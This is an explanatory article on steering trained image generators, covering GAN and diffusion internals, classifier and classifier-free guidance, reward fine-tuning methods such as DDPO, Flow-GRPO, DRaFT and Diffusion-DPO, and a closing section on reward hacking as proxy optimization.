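# Two ways to control a trained image generator: steering it with objectives and changing its internal parts

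## What are the two ways of controlling a trained image generator?

An image generator is a neural network that has learned from a large collection of pictures to turn random numbers into a new picture, usually guided by a written description called a prompt. People often want pictures that a generator does not readily produce. The Alignment Forum post *turning off lights with model editing* relates an anecdote in which prompt-writers could not get DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator, to produce a normal bedroom with the lamps switched off. One way to pursue such a picture is outside control, in which an engineer scores generated bedrooms for how well they fit the request, then changes the prompt, the random numbers or the network to raise the score. The other is inside control, in which the engineer looks for the numbers within the network that make lamps glow in its pictures, and reduces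 them.

Both strategies work on a generator that has already been trained. Where they intervene depends on how the generator works, and nearly all the research uses one of two designs.

### How a GAN makes an image

The older design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, while the discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. As the police get better at spotting fakes, the counterfeiter has to print more convincing money. Ideally, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. The discriminator is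 no longer needed after training, so control concerns only the generator.

The generator starts from a latent code, a vector of random numbers usually written *z*. Changing the code changes the bedroom in the image, and reusing a code produces the same bedroom again, provided that nothing else in the network is random. The code passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to them and passes them on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every image. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they are computed anew for each image. For example, a weight of 0.5 turns an incoming 2 into a contribution of 1 for one image, and an incoming 6 into a contribution of 3 for the next.

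In a typical GAN, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels, or units. Each grid is a coarse map of the picture, with one number for each location. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits the generator at a layer and calls that layer's activations *r*. The layers before the split compute *r* = *h*(*z*), those after it compute the image *x* = *f*(*r*), and the whole generator is *x* = *f*(*h*(*z*)) = *G*(*z*).

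The later layers compute the picture from *r* alone, so *r* must already contain whatever decides that the picture includes a lamp. That information may be concentrated in a handful of units, with the rest contributing little, or it may be spread across all the units. Inside control of this kind requires something close to the first case. One can then stop the calculation at the cut, overwrite the chosen units and let *f* finish the picture. Setting those units to zero is called ablation, and it produces the altered image *f*(0, *r*<sub>rest</sub>), where *r*<sub>rest</sub> stands for all the unchanged activations.

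In some GANs, an extra stage makes the distinction between input and internal parts less clear. *Local Relighting of Real Scenes* (Cui, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) uses one such generator, StyleGAN2. Its early layers turn *z* into a "style" vector *s*, and the remaining layers generate the image from *s*. People often treat *s* as a second latent code, but its entries count here as activations because the network computes them.

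### How a diffusion model makes an image

Lu (2026), in the textbook *Generative Models*, says that diffusion models power today's leading generators. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, brought this previously minor approach to high image quality. Training adds a known amount of random noise to a real picture and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats until a clean picture is left. The starting noise is the latent code of a diffusion model. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder then expands into pixels.

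Many recent generators use a close relative called flow matching, and its arithmetic is easier to follow. As Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, set it out, training mixes a real picture *x*<sub>0</sub> with noise *x*<sub>1</sub> in a straight line:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*) *x*<sub>0</sub> + *t* *x*<sub>1</sub>

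The state is pure noise at *t* = 1 and a picture at *t* = 0. The network learns to predict the velocity *v* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>, the direction from picture to noise. Generation moves in the opposite direction in small steps, subtracting Δ*t* times *v* from the current state at each step.

Suppose a pixel has a true value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. Halfway between them, the pixel is at 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. A step of 0.1 back toward the true value moves it to 0.32, while a single jump over the whole distance from 0.2 would take it to 0.8. The jump works less well with a real generator, because the network must estimate the velocity from a noisy state that many different pictures could have produced. Early estimates are vague, so the generator takes many small steps. A jump from any of those steps still gives an estimate of the finished picture, which an engineer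 can look at or score before generation is over.

For control, the main difference between the two kinds of generator is that a GAN runs once per image, while a diffusion model runs the same network repeatedly, commonly a few dozen times. The weights stay the same at every step, but the activations are recomputed, so someone who overwrites a unit has to choose at which steps to do it, whereas a changed weight affects all of them. A diffusion model also has a sampling path, the sequence of half-finished pictures between noise and result, which a GAN lacks. Guidance intervenes in this path by adding a correction to each denoising step that moves the picture toward a condition or a higher score.

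### How the prompt gets in

In a text-to-image system, a text encoder, itself a trained network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The image network uses these vectors as it generates the image. In the diffusion models of the early 2020s, it did so through cross-attention.

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, give the standard account. Each location in the image network produces a vector called a query. Each token produces two vectors, a key and a value. The network compares every query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives each location the corresponding weighted average of the values. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* the length of a query, the calculation is

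*M* = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*), output = *MV*

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the prompt has only two tokens, "bedroom" and "lamp", and their scaled scores at some location on the bedside table are 0 and 2. The two powers are 1 and about 7.4, so "bedroom" gets a weight of 0.12 and "lamp" gets 0.88, and most of what the location receives comes from "lamp". The matrix *M* is called the attention map. Its entries are activations, so the network computes them anew for each image and each step, but they are unusually easy to read because each column shows where one word influences the picture.

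The same mechanism makes the prompt an imprecise control. Every location in the image draws on every token at every step, so altering one word can change the whole picture. Hertz and colleagues note that adding "white" to a prompt about a dog often changes the dog's shape too, even when the random numbers stay the same.

Earlier image generators used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and expands it again, and information passed only from the words to the image. Newer generators use the multimodal diffusion transformer, which Baek and colleagues describe as the U-Net's successor. In it, text tokens and image patches form a single sequence, and each item can draw on all the others. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how the keys and values of words and patches are joined end to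 end in one list. The feed-forward layers still process each item separately. This design matters for inside control because the vector for "lamp" now picks up information about the picture as the picture forms, so the text side of the network becomes another place to look for the state of the lamp.

### Outside control and inside control

Outside control uses only the generator's inputs and scores of its outputs to decide what to change. The scores come from an objective, a function that gives an image a number. This number may be a classifier's confidence that the lamps are off, or the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments of images. A person who looks at the result and tries again plays the same role less formally. Inside control changes activations or weights that someone has chosen for what they do in the network.

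Many outside methods run calculations through the network's interior because they need a gradient, which lists, for each weight (adjustable number), how much the score would rise if that weight went up slightly. These methods still count as outside control because the gradient shows how to change millions of weights at once without showing what any weight contributes to the image.

The words "outside" and "inside" mix two questions that are better treated separately. The first is what the engineer changes, which can be the prompt, the latent code, the sampling path, the activations or the weights. The second is how the engineer chooses the change, either by looking for one that raises a score or by knowing what a part does. The table classifies five common methods by both questions.

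| Method | What changes | How the engineer picks the change | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | Tries a wording, judges the image, tries another | Outside |
| Best-of-*n* selection | The latent code: *n* codes give *n* images, and one survives | Keeps the image with the highest score | Outside |
| Reward fine-tuning | The weights | Trains further in the direction that raises the average score | Outside |
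| Unit ablation | The activations | Sets to zero the units known to draw the object | Inside |
| Direct weight editing | The weights | Rewrites the weights believed to hold a particular rule | Inside |

Reward fine-tuning is the reason for having two columns. It changes the network's weights, as direct weight editing does, so the two would be grouped together if methods were classified only by what they change. But someone can fine-tune a generator to draw unlit lamps without ever learning where the network represents lamps, while someone editing the weights directly needs a theory of where that is. How well the edit works depends on how accurate the theory is.

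*Turning off lights with model editing* suggests that fine-tuning needs someone who can evaluate the outputs well, while model editing depends on accurate hypotheses about the network's internals and might need less evaluation. The paper presents this as an optimistic speculation, and not an especially compelling one. Still, it seems right that steering with objectives can fail when the evaluator judges outputs poorly, and that changing internal parts can fail when the hypotheses about those parts are wrong.

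The five rows don't cover every case. For example, someone might darken a room by moving the latent code in a direction they know has that effect. They are changing an input, but they are relying on knowledge of what the change does, so the method fits neither definition neatly. Other methods combine the two approaches, using a score to help find the right units or set how much to change them.

### Success, side effects and cost

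Comparing methods this different takes common standards, and three will do.

Success is how often the requested change, such as turning the lamps off, appears in the images that should show it. If an engineer has spent a thousand steps raising a score, a high score is poor evidence that the lamps are off, because the optimizer may have found another way to raise it. This failure is called reward hacking, and the remedy is to have people check the images or to use a measure that played no part in the optimization.

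A side effect is any change beyond the one requested, in the same image or in others. The cleanest test within one image is to generate it with and without the control, keeping the latent code and prompt fixed, so that any difference comes from the control. Some differences are legitimate. For example, turning off a lamp should also remove its glow from the wall, and a method that leaves the glow has changed too little. Changes to the weights need a wider check because they can affect every later image, including images unrelated to the request. Loss of variety is also a side effect, as when a generator successfully removes the lamp but produces the same bedroom for every request.

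The methods differ in how much computing, data and human work they need, and in when they need it. Best-of-16 selection needs no training but generates sixteen images for every one it delivers. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computing and many judgments of images at the start, but generating each image afterwards takes no more computing than usual. Finding the right units takes labelled examples and patient work, after which switching them off takes almost no computing. The methods also require different levels of access. Someone who can use a commercial generator only through its website can rewrite the prompt and pick among the results, but cannot change an activation.

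## How does steering with an objective work?

An objective on its own is a poor description of a good picture. A detector that checks for lit lamps would give full marks to an unlit bedroom, but also to a black rectangle. Engineers therefore usually want a compromise, in which scores rise while the pictures stay close to what the generator would have made anyway. One formula expresses that compromise, and most methods of outside control approximate it in some way:

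*p*∗(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained generator produces picture *x*, *r*(*x*) is the picture's score, and *p*∗(*x*) is its probability after steering. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. A large β leaves the generator almost unchanged, and lowering β gives the score more influence until it dominates.

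Suppose a generator makes images of bedrooms. Most have bright lamps, some have dim lamps, and one in a hundred has the lamps off.

| Kind of image | Probability before | Score | After steering, β = 1 | After steering, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright lamps | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.0006 |
| Dim lamps | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| Lamps off | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.996 |

With β = 1, the three probabilities are proportional to 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.245 and 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, 1.346, gives the fourth column. Unlit rooms are now fifteen times as common, but most pictures still show bright lamps because the generator made so many of them before steering. With β = 0.25, the exponent is four times as large, and unlit rooms make up about 99.6% of the pictures.

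The formula solves a maximization problem. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to maximize its average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new generator's pictures, of the logarithm of each picture's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the new generator shifts toward pictures that the original rarely made. In the bedroom example with β = 1, leaving the generator alone gives 0.12. Always drawing unlit rooms gives 3 − 4.61 = −1.61. The mixture in the table gives 0.63 − 0.33 = 0.30, and no other mixture gives more.

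The formula multiplies the generator's probability for each picture by a factor that depends on the picture's score. A picture with zero probability therefore stays at zero however high its score, and a very rare picture needs a very high score to become common.

### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-*n* selection keeps the highest-scoring of *n* pictures. With *n* = 16, at least one of the bedrooms is unlit with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.15. This happens to be about the same as the share of unlit rooms under the target with β = 1, but the other two shares differ. The selected room has bright lamps only if all sixteen do, which has probability 0.90<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.19. It is dim in the remaining two thirds of cases. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a picture that scores 1.1 beats one that scores 1 just as surely as a picture that scores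 3 does. The target formula also depends on the size of the gap.

Keeping one of every *n* generated pictures can multiply the probability of any kind of picture by at most *n*, so rare requests require generating many pictures. Getting an unlit bedroom 99.6% of the time would take about 560 generated bedrooms for each one kept.

An early large-scale example used DALL-E, the text-to-image system that OpenAI presented in 2021. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) shows DALL-E pictures that were each ranked best of 256 using CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one of which turns a picture into a vector *f*(*x*) while the other turns a caption into a vector *g*(*c*). Training makes the dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*c*) high when the caption belongs to the picture and low when it does not, so it can be used to score how well a picture matches a prompt. Selection can only find pictures that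 the generator already makes, and human evaluators preferred the pictures from GLIDE, a newer diffusion model, even when DALL-E's pictures were selected this way.

### Rewriting the prompt or optimizing the noise

Rewriting the prompt changes which pictures the generator makes. People mostly do this by hand, but a program can do it too. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 2022 project by Hao and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to improve prompts. Reinforcement learning methods work by trial and error, making a choice more likely when a high reward follows it.

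A prompt can't request a property that captions never mention. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of file size. Captions on the web rarely state how many kilobytes a picture takes up, so a generator trained on them has little chance to learn what "a small file" looks like. But a program can measure file size instantly, so it is easy to use as an objective.

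The latent code allows a finer search than the prompt does. In a GAN, the picture is *G*(*z*), so its score *r*(*G*(*z*)) depends on the code *z* alone. If the scorer is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the picture changes the score smoothly, then backpropagation can find the gradient. Backpropagation works backward from the score through each calculation that led to it. The optimizer then repeats the update

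*z* ← *z* + η ∇<sub>*z*</sub> *r*(*G*(*z*))

where η is a small step size and ∇<sub>*z*</sub> denotes the gradient with respect to *z*.

The starting noise of a diffusion model can play the same role, although the gradient must then pass back through every denoising step. Clark and colleagues describe a 2023 method of this kind, Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL). It needs no training phase, but each picture takes much longer to make because the optimization starts over for every prompt and objective.

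Codes come from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, so the common target, rewritten for codes, is proportional to exp(−‖*z*‖²/2 + *r*(*G*(*z*))/β). The first term penalizes codes much longer than those the generator received in training. The simple update above omits this term, and it ends at a single high-scoring code rather than a spread of codes that follows the target.

### Guiding each denoising step

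*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) develops classifier guidance, in which a network that recognizes classes of image supplies the correction to each denoising step.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. If *y* is the wanted label, such as "lamps off", then

*p*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)

The denominator is the same for every picture, so the distribution of wanted pictures is proportional to *p*(*x*)·*p*(*y* | *x*). This is the common target with log *p*(*y* | *x*) as the score and β = 1. The generator supplies *p*(*x*) and the classifier supplies *p*(*y* | *x*).

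The remaining problem is to apply the rule one step at a time. In a standard diffusion model, each step draws the next state *x* from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, which the network predicts, and covariance Σ, which describes the spread. The logarithm of its probability is

−½ (*x* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − μ) + constant

To this, Bayes' rule adds log *p*(*y* | *x*). When the steps are small, the next state lands close to μ, and over such a short distance a straight line describes the classifier's output well enough: log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ constant + (*x* − μ)<sup>T</sup>*g*, where *g* is the gradient at μ. Adding the two expressions and completing the square gives

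−½ (*x* − μ − Σ*g*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − μ − Σ*g*) + constant

This is a Gaussian with the same spread as before and a mean of μ + Σ*g*. The sampler computes the usual prediction, shifts it by Σ*g* and adds the usual noise. For example, if the network predicts 0.20 for a pixel, with a variance of 0.01 and a classifier gradient of 3, the new mean is 0.23. Some samplers add no noise during generation, so they have no spread to use in this shift. For these, the same paper subtracts a multiple of the classifier's gradient from the predicted noise.

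Engineers usually multiply the shift by a guidance scale *s*. Since *s* times log *p*(*y* | *x*) is the logarithm of *p*(*y* | *x*)<sup>*s*</sup>, the target becomes *p*(*x*)·*p*(*y* | *x*)<sup>*s*</sup>, which is the common target with β = 1/*s*. According to Bayes' rule, a scale of 1 should be exactly right, but it was too weak in the first experiments, which used a model trained on the ImageNet photo collection without class labels. The classifier gave the intended classes a probability of around 50%, and the pictures did not look like those classes. Larger scales raised this probability to nearly 100% and, when the intended class was corgi, produced recognizable corgis.

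Stronger guidance makes pictures more realistic but less varied. The paper measured this on a second model that already received the class label as an input. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.82 at a scale of 1 and 0.88 at a scale of 10. Recall, roughly the share of the real pictures' variety that the generator covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then to 0.32. The bedroom table shows the same trade-off, with one kind of picture replacing the others as β shrinks.

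### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance requires a second network, and a standard image classifier won't work because most of the states it has to classify are full of noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also worried that part of the improvement on automatic measures might be spurious. Those measures rely on classifiers, and following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a picture to change a classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows.

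Their alternative applies Bayes' rule in the other direction. A generator that can work both with a prompt *c* and without one already contains an implicit classifier:

*p*(*c* | *x*<sub>t</sub>) ∝ *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *c*) / *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)

Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the ratio into a difference:

∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*<sub>t</sub>) = ∇ log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *c*) − ∇ log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)

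A diffusion model estimates both terms on the right, because the noise it predicts is a negative multiple of the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture. The difference between its noise predictions with and without the prompt can therefore replace the classifier's gradient.

A single network can learn to make both. During training, engineers replace the prompt with an empty one, written ∅, for a fraction of the examples (20% in GLIDE). During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

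ε̂ = ε(*x*<sub>t</sub>, ∅) + *s* · [ε(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *c*) − ε(*x*<sub>t</sub>, ∅)]

With *s* = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger *s* exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the network predicts noise of 0.2 at some pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it, *s* = 3 gives 0.5. Ho and Salimans write *s* as 1 + *w* and give the target as *p*(*x* | *c*)·*p*(*c* | *x*)<sup>*w*</sup>. This is the common target again, with the prompted model as the starting point, log *p*(*c* | *x*) as the score and β = 1/*w*.

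The match is only approximate because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier. The method is also narrower than classifier guidance, because the only score it can raise is the model's own estimate of how well the picture fits the prompt. It can make a bedroom fit the words "lamps off" more closely, but it cannot steer the image toward a smaller file size or a higher rating from a reward model.

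### CLIP guidance and the GLIDE comparison

For free-form text, the early rival was CLIP guidance. It keeps the formula for classifier guidance and puts CLIP's matching score in place of the classifier:

μ̂ = μ + *s* Σ ∇(*f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)·*g*(*c*))

Like a classifier, CLIP has to judge noisy pictures, but the public version was trained only on clean ones. Artists still got promising results with it by using tricks such as scoring many altered copies of the picture. Nichol and colleagues trained a CLIP model on noisy pictures and found that, even without those tricks, it worked better than the public one. Another option is to estimate the finished picture in a single jump from any step and score that estimate. Clark and colleagues note that this has a similar problem, because early estimates are blurry and scorers have seldom been trained on blurry pictures.

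In 2021, GLIDE compared CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance on the same text-to-image diffusion model, which had 3.5 billion weights. Human evaluators preferred classifier-free guidance for both photorealism and how well the picture matched its caption. The comparison was reasonably fair because CLIP guidance used a CLIP model trained on noisy images. Evaluators also preferred GLIDE with classifier-free guidance to DALL-E 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for caption match.

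Classifier-free guidance gave better pictures without a second network. In 2023, Clark and colleagues described it as a common part of text-to-image systems and used it in their own experiments with a weight of 7.5. Guidance by a separate scorer is still useful when the request is hard to put into a prompt. Clark and colleagues mention face-recognition models and object detectors as sources of guidance.

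### Training on weighted samples

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself. A simple way to fine-tune toward the common target is to generate many pictures, weight each by exp(*r*/β), and continue ordinary training on the weighted collection. Of a thousand generated bedrooms, about 900 would have bright lamps, 90 would have dim lamps and 10 would have the lamps off. With β = 1, the weights make these count as 900, 245 and 201 pictures, which matches the proportions in the table.

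This recipe is called reward-weighted regression. (Black and colleagues write the weight as exp(β*r*), so their β is the inverse of the one here.) The recipe would work exactly if ordinary training maximized the probability of the training pictures. But a diffusion model trains by predicting noise, and that loss only bounds the probability, so Black and colleagues conclude that the recipe optimizes the reward "only very approximately". Their replacement uses the probability of each denoising step, which is easy to calculate, instead of the probability of the whole picture.

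### Policy gradients: DDPO

Black and colleagues named their method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. It treats the making of a picture as a series of decisions, one for each denoising step, with a reward at the end. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generate pictures for a batch of prompts, keeping every half-finished state.
2. Score the finished pictures.
3. For each step of each picture, work out which change to the weights would have made that step more probable, and multiply the change by the picture's score.
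4. Add up these changes, move the weights a little in that direction, and start again with new pictures.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, the gradient of the average score is

∇<sub>θ</sub> E[*r*] = E[ *r*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *c*) · Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>t−1</sub> | *x*<sub>t</sub>, *c*) ]

where E stands for an average over generated pictures and Σ<sub>t</sub> for a sum over steps. The sum appears because the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian, so making it more probable means moving the network's predicted mean toward the state that the sampler actually drew.

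The score enters the formula only as a number, so it does not have to be differentiable. A variant of DDPO uses each batch of images for several updates. It reweights the images by how much more or less probable they have become under the updated model, and it limits how much one batch can change the model's weights.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available diffusion model, DDPO outperformed two versions of reward-weighted regression on all three objectives tested: smaller files, larger files and higher aesthetic ratings from a network trained on 176,000 human judgments. Black and colleagues also trained the model to follow unusual prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt. The original model never succeeded with the dolphin, so training on that prompt alone would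 have had no success to reinforce. The model improved on it by training on many prompts together, because what it learned from the easier ones carried over. The target formula allows no such transfer because it treats every picture separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them.

DDPO has no β. It simply pushes the average score up, and the engineer decides when to stop.

### Policy gradients for flow models: Flow-GRPO

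DDPO depends on randomness at every step. Flow matching models have none after the starting noise, so there are no step probabilities to raise. Liu and colleagues solved this by changing the sampler. At each step it removes slightly more of the old noise than usual and adds some fresh noise:

*x*<sub>t−Δt</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> − [*v* + (σ<sub>t</sub>²/2*t*)(*x*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − *t*)*v*)] Δ*t* + σ<sub>t</sub> √Δ*t* · ε

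The expression *x*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − *t*)*v* is the model's current estimate of the original noise, σ<sub>t</sub> sets how much randomness to add, and ε is a fresh random draw. In the limit of small steps, the extra noise removal offsets the fresh noise, so the pictures at every noise level follow the same distribution as before.

Halfway through generation, the pixel from the account of flow matching had a value of 0.2 and a velocity of −1.2, and an ordinary step of 0.1 took it to 0.32. The estimate of its noise is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4. With σ<sub>t</sub> = 0.7, the new sampler takes the pixel to about 0.34 on average, with random variation of about 0.22 either way. Because of this variation, different runs take different paths, and training can favour the better ones.

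Flow-GRPO compares pictures made for the same prompt to decide which paths are better. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first used on language models. Each picture's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four pictures scores 1 and the others score 0, the first gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the steps that led to the first picture more probable and the steps that led to the others less probable. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero, so their scores don't change the model.

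Flow-GRPO also includes the KL penalty that DDPO lacks. In this setting, the penalty amounts to the squared difference between the velocities that the new and original models predict. Flow-GRPO generates its training pictures in 10 steps, although the finished model uses 40, which makes training more than four times as fast. The training pictures are worse as a result, but their scores still separate good ones from bad ones.

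Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in this way on prompts that specify the number, colour and position of objects. Its accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks such prompts with an object detector, rose from 63% to 95%. The training reward came from the same kind of check, so this figure alone could overstate the gain. Other tests support a real but smaller improvement. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses quite different objects and relations, the score for placing objects correctly in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell slightly. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model's accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

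Later work has changed both the algorithm and the source of the reward. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports faster learning than Flow-GRPO on the same Stable Diffusion model with the same reward, although the comparison covers only 50 training steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes Adv-GRPO, which replaces the fixed reward model with a GAN-style discriminator that trains alongside the generator. Human evaluators preferred its results to those of Flow-GRPO and the untrained model more than 70% of the time.

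### Backpropagation through the reward: DRaFT

Policy gradient methods use only one number from each picture, its score. A differentiable scorer also provides a gradient, which shows how the score would change if each pixel changed. Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), the method of Clark and colleagues, uses this gradient. It generates a picture, scores it, and carries the gradient backward from the score through the pixels and the denoising steps to the model's weights.

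Two techniques limit memory use. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights *W* and trains a small addition to them. A layer then computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W*. The second technique stores only the state at the start of each denoising step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

Going back through all 50 steps made the gradients enormous, and training went better when Clark and colleagues went back through fewer. Going back through only the last step used computing time most efficiently. It still changed the whole generation process, because the same weights act at every step. A refinement that adds new noise to the finished picture, denoises it again and averages the resulting gradients roughly doubled the efficiency for about 10% more computing.

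On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DRaFT raised the aesthetic score, an objective whose gradient is available, more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. Clark and colleagues extended the approach to file size by writing a differentiable version of JPEG compression, and to removing objects by using a detector's confidence as a penalty. Before training, most pictures for a prompt about a farmers' market had people in the background. The examples they show from after training contain only vegetables. Switching off a lamp could work the same way, given a good enough lamp detector. But some rewards, such as the number of spelling mistakes on a sign, change in whole steps and have no useful gradient, so policy gradients remain the natural choice for them.

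DRaFT's basic objective has no KL penalty either. With LoRA, an engineer can instead set the strength of the change after training by multiplying the added term *BAx* by a number below one, which moves the generator smoothly back toward the original.

### Preference training without a reward model: Diffusion-DPO

Many objectives start with people choosing between two pictures. The usual procedure trains a reward model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the generator for a higher predicted reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks: the reinforcement learning stage is unstable, it needs new pictures for every update, several large networks have to run at once, and training can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

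It does so by solving the common target for the score:

*r*(*x*) = β log(*p*∗(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) + constant

The constant is the same for all pictures with the same prompt, so a steered generator implies a score for every picture, based on how much more probable steering has made it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices, gives the probability that a person prefers picture *x*<sup>+</sup> to picture *x*<sup>−</sup> as σ(*r*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Subtracting one score from the other removes the unknown constant, so people's choices can train the generator directly.

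In the bedroom example with β = 1, steering multiplied the probability of unlit rooms by 14.9 and that of bright ones by 0.74. The logarithms of these factors are 2.70 and −0.30, and they differ by 3, the same as the gap between the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 means people would prefer the unlit room 95% of the time. DPO reverses this calculation, starting from the choices people made and adjusting the generator until its probabilities agree with them.

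With diffusion models, the probability of a finished picture is again hard to calculate. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Diffusion-DPO uses a bound on the loss over the whole denoising path and approximates it with ordinary noise-prediction errors. Each update takes a preferred and a rejected picture and adds noise to both. Two networks, the one in training and a frozen copy of the original, then predict that noise. The loss falls when the network in training improves on the frozen copy more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. For example, if the frozen copy has an error of 0.10 on both pictures, errors of 0.08 on the preferred one and 0.11 on the rejected one would lower the loss.

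The whole procedure can run on a fixed collection of pairs, without generating any pictures. This saves computation, but the model gets no feedback on its own new mistakes. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with versions of DPO for flow models, including one that kept generating new pairs, and report that Flow-GRPO performed much better. However, they were testing their own method, and Flow-GRPO works best when a program can check the answer, as it can with counting and spelling.

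Developers of large image models have tried preference training too. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, applies Diffusion-DPO to models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights. It trains only LoRA additions, for 4,000 updates on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. The tuned models generally made more attractive pictures with better spelling, and the paper reports that people preferred them in a vote covering 128 prompts, with about three voters per comparison. The paper presents the experiment as a check that its models respond to preference training, so it is unclear whether the publicly released weights had received it.

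## Why does pushing harder on an objective eventually make images worse?

An engineer who raises a score usually cares about something else, such as whether people like the picture or whether the room really looks unlit. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that true objective. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, adopt a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that compares the two. Write *J*(π, *R*) for the average of a score *R* over the pictures that a generator π makes. A proxy *R̃* is hackable, relative to a starting generator π<sub>ref</sub> and a true score *R*, if

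*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π<sub>ref</sub>, *R*) for some π that maximizes *J*(π, *R̃*)

In words, a generator with the best possible proxy score does worse on the true score than the generator that training started from.

The definition concerns only the end point of optimization, so a little optimization may still help. Suppose the third kind of picture in the bedroom table is really a black rectangle with a true value of 0, which the scorer mistakenly gives a 3. The measured average then climbs from 0.12 to 0.63 at β = 1 and 2.99 at β = 0.25. The true average doubles from 0.09 to 0.18 at β = 1, then falls to 0.003 at β = 0.25. It rises at first because mild steering also favours the dim rooms, whose score is accurate.

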